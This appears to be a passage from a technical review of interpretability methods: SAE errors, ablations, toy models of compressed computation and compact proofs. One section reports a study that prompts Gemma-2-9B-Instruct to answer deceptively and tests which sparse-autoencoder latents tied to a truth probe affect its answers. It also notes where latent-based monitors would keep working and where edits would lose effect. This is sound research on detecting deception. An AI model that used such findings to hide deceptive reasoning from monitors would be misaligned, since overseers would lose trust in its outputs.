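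A weak response from the latents does not by itself show that information is hidden in the error, because the model may barely distinguish the original sentence from the edited one. Researchers also need to measure how much the activation changes. Even a large change in the error would not show that the model uses the distinction. Balogh's training method also makes latents respond to edits that a researcher chose in advance, which may not reflect distinctions the model uses.

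### Swapping errors between prompts

Removing an SAE's error shows how much the output depends on the error, but not whether it depends on anything in the error that is specific to the prompt. An SAE might leave out nearly the same vector for every prompt, and later layers might need that vector to work normally. Swapping errors between prompts can show whether the prompt-specific part matters.

In a hypothetical example, a model's log-odds of the right answer on a prompt are 4.0 when a researcher adds the SAE's true error to its reconstruction and 2.5 with no error added, so the error adds 1.5 to the log-odds. The researcher then adds the error from a different prompt instead, taken at the same layer and the corresponding token.

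- If the score is 2.6, the other prompt's error restored only 0.1 of the missing 1.5. This points to a signal specific to the original prompt.
- If the score is 3.9, the other error restored 1.4, or 93% of the loss. This points to a constant offset that the errors share.

The researcher could test for a constant offset by adding the average error over many prompts to the reconstruction. If the error is a constant offset, this should also bring the score close to 3.9. Such an offset is easy to correct and gives no reason to suspect hidden reasoning about the prompt.

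The result of 2.6 is harder to interpret. The swapped error might restore an offset that raises the score by 1.5 and also add misleading information that lowers it by 1.4. This interference would be obvious if the score fell below 2.5, but it could go unnoticed at 2.6. It helps to use errors from many prompts and group them by the property in question. If errors from prompts with the same answer restore the score and errors from prompts with other answers do not, the error probably carries information about the answer. A random vector of the same length is another useful control, and one could also swap the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately.

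A successful swap still does not show that the error contains a computation. An earlier layer may have computed the answer using components the researcher has already explained, and the error may only carry the result forward.

### Directions that a probe finds and directions that the model uses

Earlier researchers tested whether models use the information that probes find. In a method called amnesic probing, they removed that information and measured the effect on the model. They found that a property could be easy to detect without being important for the model's task.

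Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) made the same distinction among individual latents in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions deceptively, then ranked the SAE's 16,384 latents in two ways. The first ranking was by how closely each latent's direction aligned with an existing probe for whether a statement is true, and the second was by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to that latent. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings.

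The next step was to subtract sets of latents from the activation and count how often the model's answer changed. The table also shows the relative change in the probe's output.

| What was subtracted | Answers that changed | Change in probe output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | – |
| 16 latents chosen by alignment and activation strength | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 latents high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
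| 16 latents most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 latents with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random latents | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Subtracting the latents most aligned with the probe changed the probe's output about three times as much as subtracting the latents high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. It changed fewer answers even though these latents accounted for more of the activation's length (13.9%, compared with 5.7%). A probe's weights alone are therefore a poor guide to what the model uses. They are much more informative when combined with how strongly the latents are active, as the second row shows.

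Removing 96 of the 126 latents that were high in both rankings changed 31% of the answers, but removing all 126 changed only 10%, because the last 30 pushed the answer the other way.

These latents seem to push the model toward answering "True". When they were ablated in a run with 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. Removing the latents does not make the model honest, so the ablation does not show that they implement deception.

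Tiwari and colleagues subtracted latents from the true activation, which left the SAE's error in place. That error was substantial, with a normalized squared error of 0.21, but the experiment provides no evidence about whether the model uses it. A similar test could remove the probe's direction from the error alone. The main results also come from only one model, one layer and one SAE.

### Fifteen ablated latents and redundancy

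A model may keep working after an ablation because it did not use the removed part, because something else carries the same information, or because the effect was too small to change the answer. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) reports a case whose interpretation depends on telling these explanations apart.

Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on GPT-2 small's last-token activations at layer 9 in the task with Mary and John, using 16 names. For every name, at least one latent was strongly active when that name was the right answer and much less active when it was the wrong one. Ablating fifteen of these latents together lowered the model's average preference for the right name from 3.71 to 3.33 logits, and the model still answered 98.4% of the prompts correctly.

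In Munigety, ablating the top ten latents together lowered the preference by an average of 0.39. Munigety concludes that the model has redundant pathways and that the latents capture only part of a distributed code, but small, separate effects can explain the result without any redundancy among the ten. The ten latents correspond to ten different names, and each prompt has only one right answer, so ablating all ten usually removes just one latent that matters for that answer. Ablating these latents one at a time lowered the preference by an average of 0.65 on prompts where the ablated latent's name was correct. If all 16 names are correct equally often, ablating the ten together should lower the overall average by 10/16 of this, or 0.41, which is close to the measured 0.39.

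Accuracy is also an insensitive measure here, because the model's answer changes only if the odds of the right name over the wrong one fall below even. A preference of 3.71 corresponds to odds of about 41 to 1, and 3.33 to about 28 to 1.

Some other part of the model must still supply most of the preference, but the SAE's reconstruction error is unlikely to be the source. The full SAE explained 99.7% of the variance, while the fifteen latents explained 30.7%, so most of the remainder in this study consists of latents that Munigety did not interpret. Attention heads in later layers may also copy the name from earlier in the prompt, bypassing the ablated latents.

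Removing two parts separately and then together tests whether they are redundant. In an invented example, a score of 4.0 falls to 3.6 without a set of latents and to 3.5 without the SAE's error. If the effects are independent, removing both should lower the score to about 3.1. If removing both lowered it to 0.5 instead, that would suggest that either part can largely replace the other. If removing the error alone lowered the score to 0.5, the latents could not replace it, and the error would be the better place to look for the missing signal.

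Munigety's tests with reworded prompts also show that the information in latents and the model's use of it can change separately. On the new wording, the latents were still strongly active, and each could still identify its name perfectly. But ablating them on prompts with their own name had an average effect of only 0.42 logits, down from 0.89. A monitor based on these latents would have kept working, but an edit based on them would have lost about half its effect.

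### Compressed computation

Researchers can most easily find out what a network computes with its remainder in a toy model, where they can change the suspected noise directly. Braun and colleagues built such a model to test parameter decomposition. It receives 100 numbers, most of them zero and the rest between −1 and 1, and has to return x + ReLU(x) for each number x. A path around the neurons already carries x, so the model's 50 neurons should only have to compute ReLU(x) for each of the 100 numbers.

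A network that used one neuron per function could compute 50 of them perfectly and ignore the rest. Each ignored function has an average squared error of

½ ∫₀¹ x² dx = 1/6

so the average over all 100 functions is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network did better than this on sparse inputs. It appeared to compute more functions than it had neurons, which researchers call computation in superposition. Braun and colleagues themselves suspected that something subtly different might be happening.

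Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an apparent source of noise. The network stores its 100 inputs along random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. These directions overlap slightly, typically by about 0.03, so the path around the neurons returns x − Mx instead of x, where x is now the list of all 100 inputs and the matrix M contains the overlaps. To produce the right output, the neurons have to supply

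ReLU(x) + Mx

Bhagat and colleagues rebuilt the task with M as a separate, adjustable term. With M set to zero, the network no longer achieved a loss below 0.0833 on sparse inputs. When they removed M from a trained network and continued training, its loss immediately returned to that level. For random versions of M, the network's advantage grew with the size of M's entries, up to a standard deviation of about 0.03. The neurons also mostly read from and wrote to the 50 directions most closely associated with M.

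These interventions are strong evidence that the network's advantage comes from the mixing term. An explanation that described only the 100 ReLU functions and dismissed the overlaps as noise would have misidentified what the network had learned. The account is still incomplete, because weights that Bhagat and colleagues constructed from M alone also beat 0.0833 over a range of noise levels but did not do as well as the trained network. The 0.0833 baseline also assumes that M is zero, and they did not calculate how the best one-neuron-per-function solution would score when it is not.

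A similar network can compute in superposition if the training loss favors it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the path around the neurons, and with it the mixing term. They then trained the network on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily than the square does. If half of the functions have an error of 0.4 and the rest have none, the average squared error is 0.08, the same as if every function had an error of about 0.28. The average fourth power is twice as high in the first case, so training on the fourth power favors spreading the error evenly.

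The new network learned all 100 functions about equally well, and its loss was about 1/28 that of a network that computes 50 functions and ignores the rest. Each input activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10–12 combinations. The output weights approximately decode these combinations. Training on squared error still produced the network that ignores 50 functions.

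Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim described most of the network with its list of combinations and three numbers: one value for all the large input weights, one for all the small ones, and a scale for the output. A network built from this description had a loss 13% higher than the original's. When they fitted each input weight individually, the difference fell to 5%, so variation among the weights that might look like noise improves the network's performance. Neurons in more combinations have smaller weights, which explains about two-thirds of the variance in the large weights, but the researchers do not fully understand the rest.

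### What unexplained parts do to a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested explanations by using them to prove that a model reaches a certain accuracy. Wherever an explanation leaves something out, the proof must assume that the missing part takes the value that most harms performance. The researchers call this pessimal ablation. It is stricter than testing with adversarial masks, because an adversary may miss the worst case, while a proof has to cover it. *Evaluating Explanations* treats such proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a mechanism, since an accurate explanation should give a tight guarantee and a simple one should give a short proof.

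Researchers trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has a single attention head, which attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the next lower one and copies what it attends to. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

One can prove this figure without any explanation of how the model works by checking all 16.8 million possible inputs, which takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A proof that divides the model into separate paths needs 2²⁵ operations but guarantees an accuracy of only 95.3%. Proofs that rely on more of the explanation need about 2²¹ operations, and the best of these guarantees 70.2%.

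Some of the unexplained parts have no measurable role in the task. One term makes attention depend on the order of the numbers, which should not affect the answer. Setting it to zero left the average accuracy essentially unchanged, at 99.93%. A proof must still account for such a term, because it has to rule out harmful effects on every input.

These worst cases add up, even if the terms largely cancel in practice. In an invented example, the right answer leads by 1.0 and each of four unexplained terms can lower that lead by 0.3. The proof must cover the case where all four do, which lowers the lead by 1.2, so it cannot count the answer as correct. Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors" and consider them a key obstacle to short proofs about larger models, which have more components whose errors can combine.

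A weak guarantee may therefore mean only that nobody has found a short proof that the leftover terms are harmless, so it is not evidence that the remainder computes anything. The guarantee also depends on the mathematical technique. Without one refinement, the proof that guaranteed 70.2% guaranteed only 34.9% for the same models.
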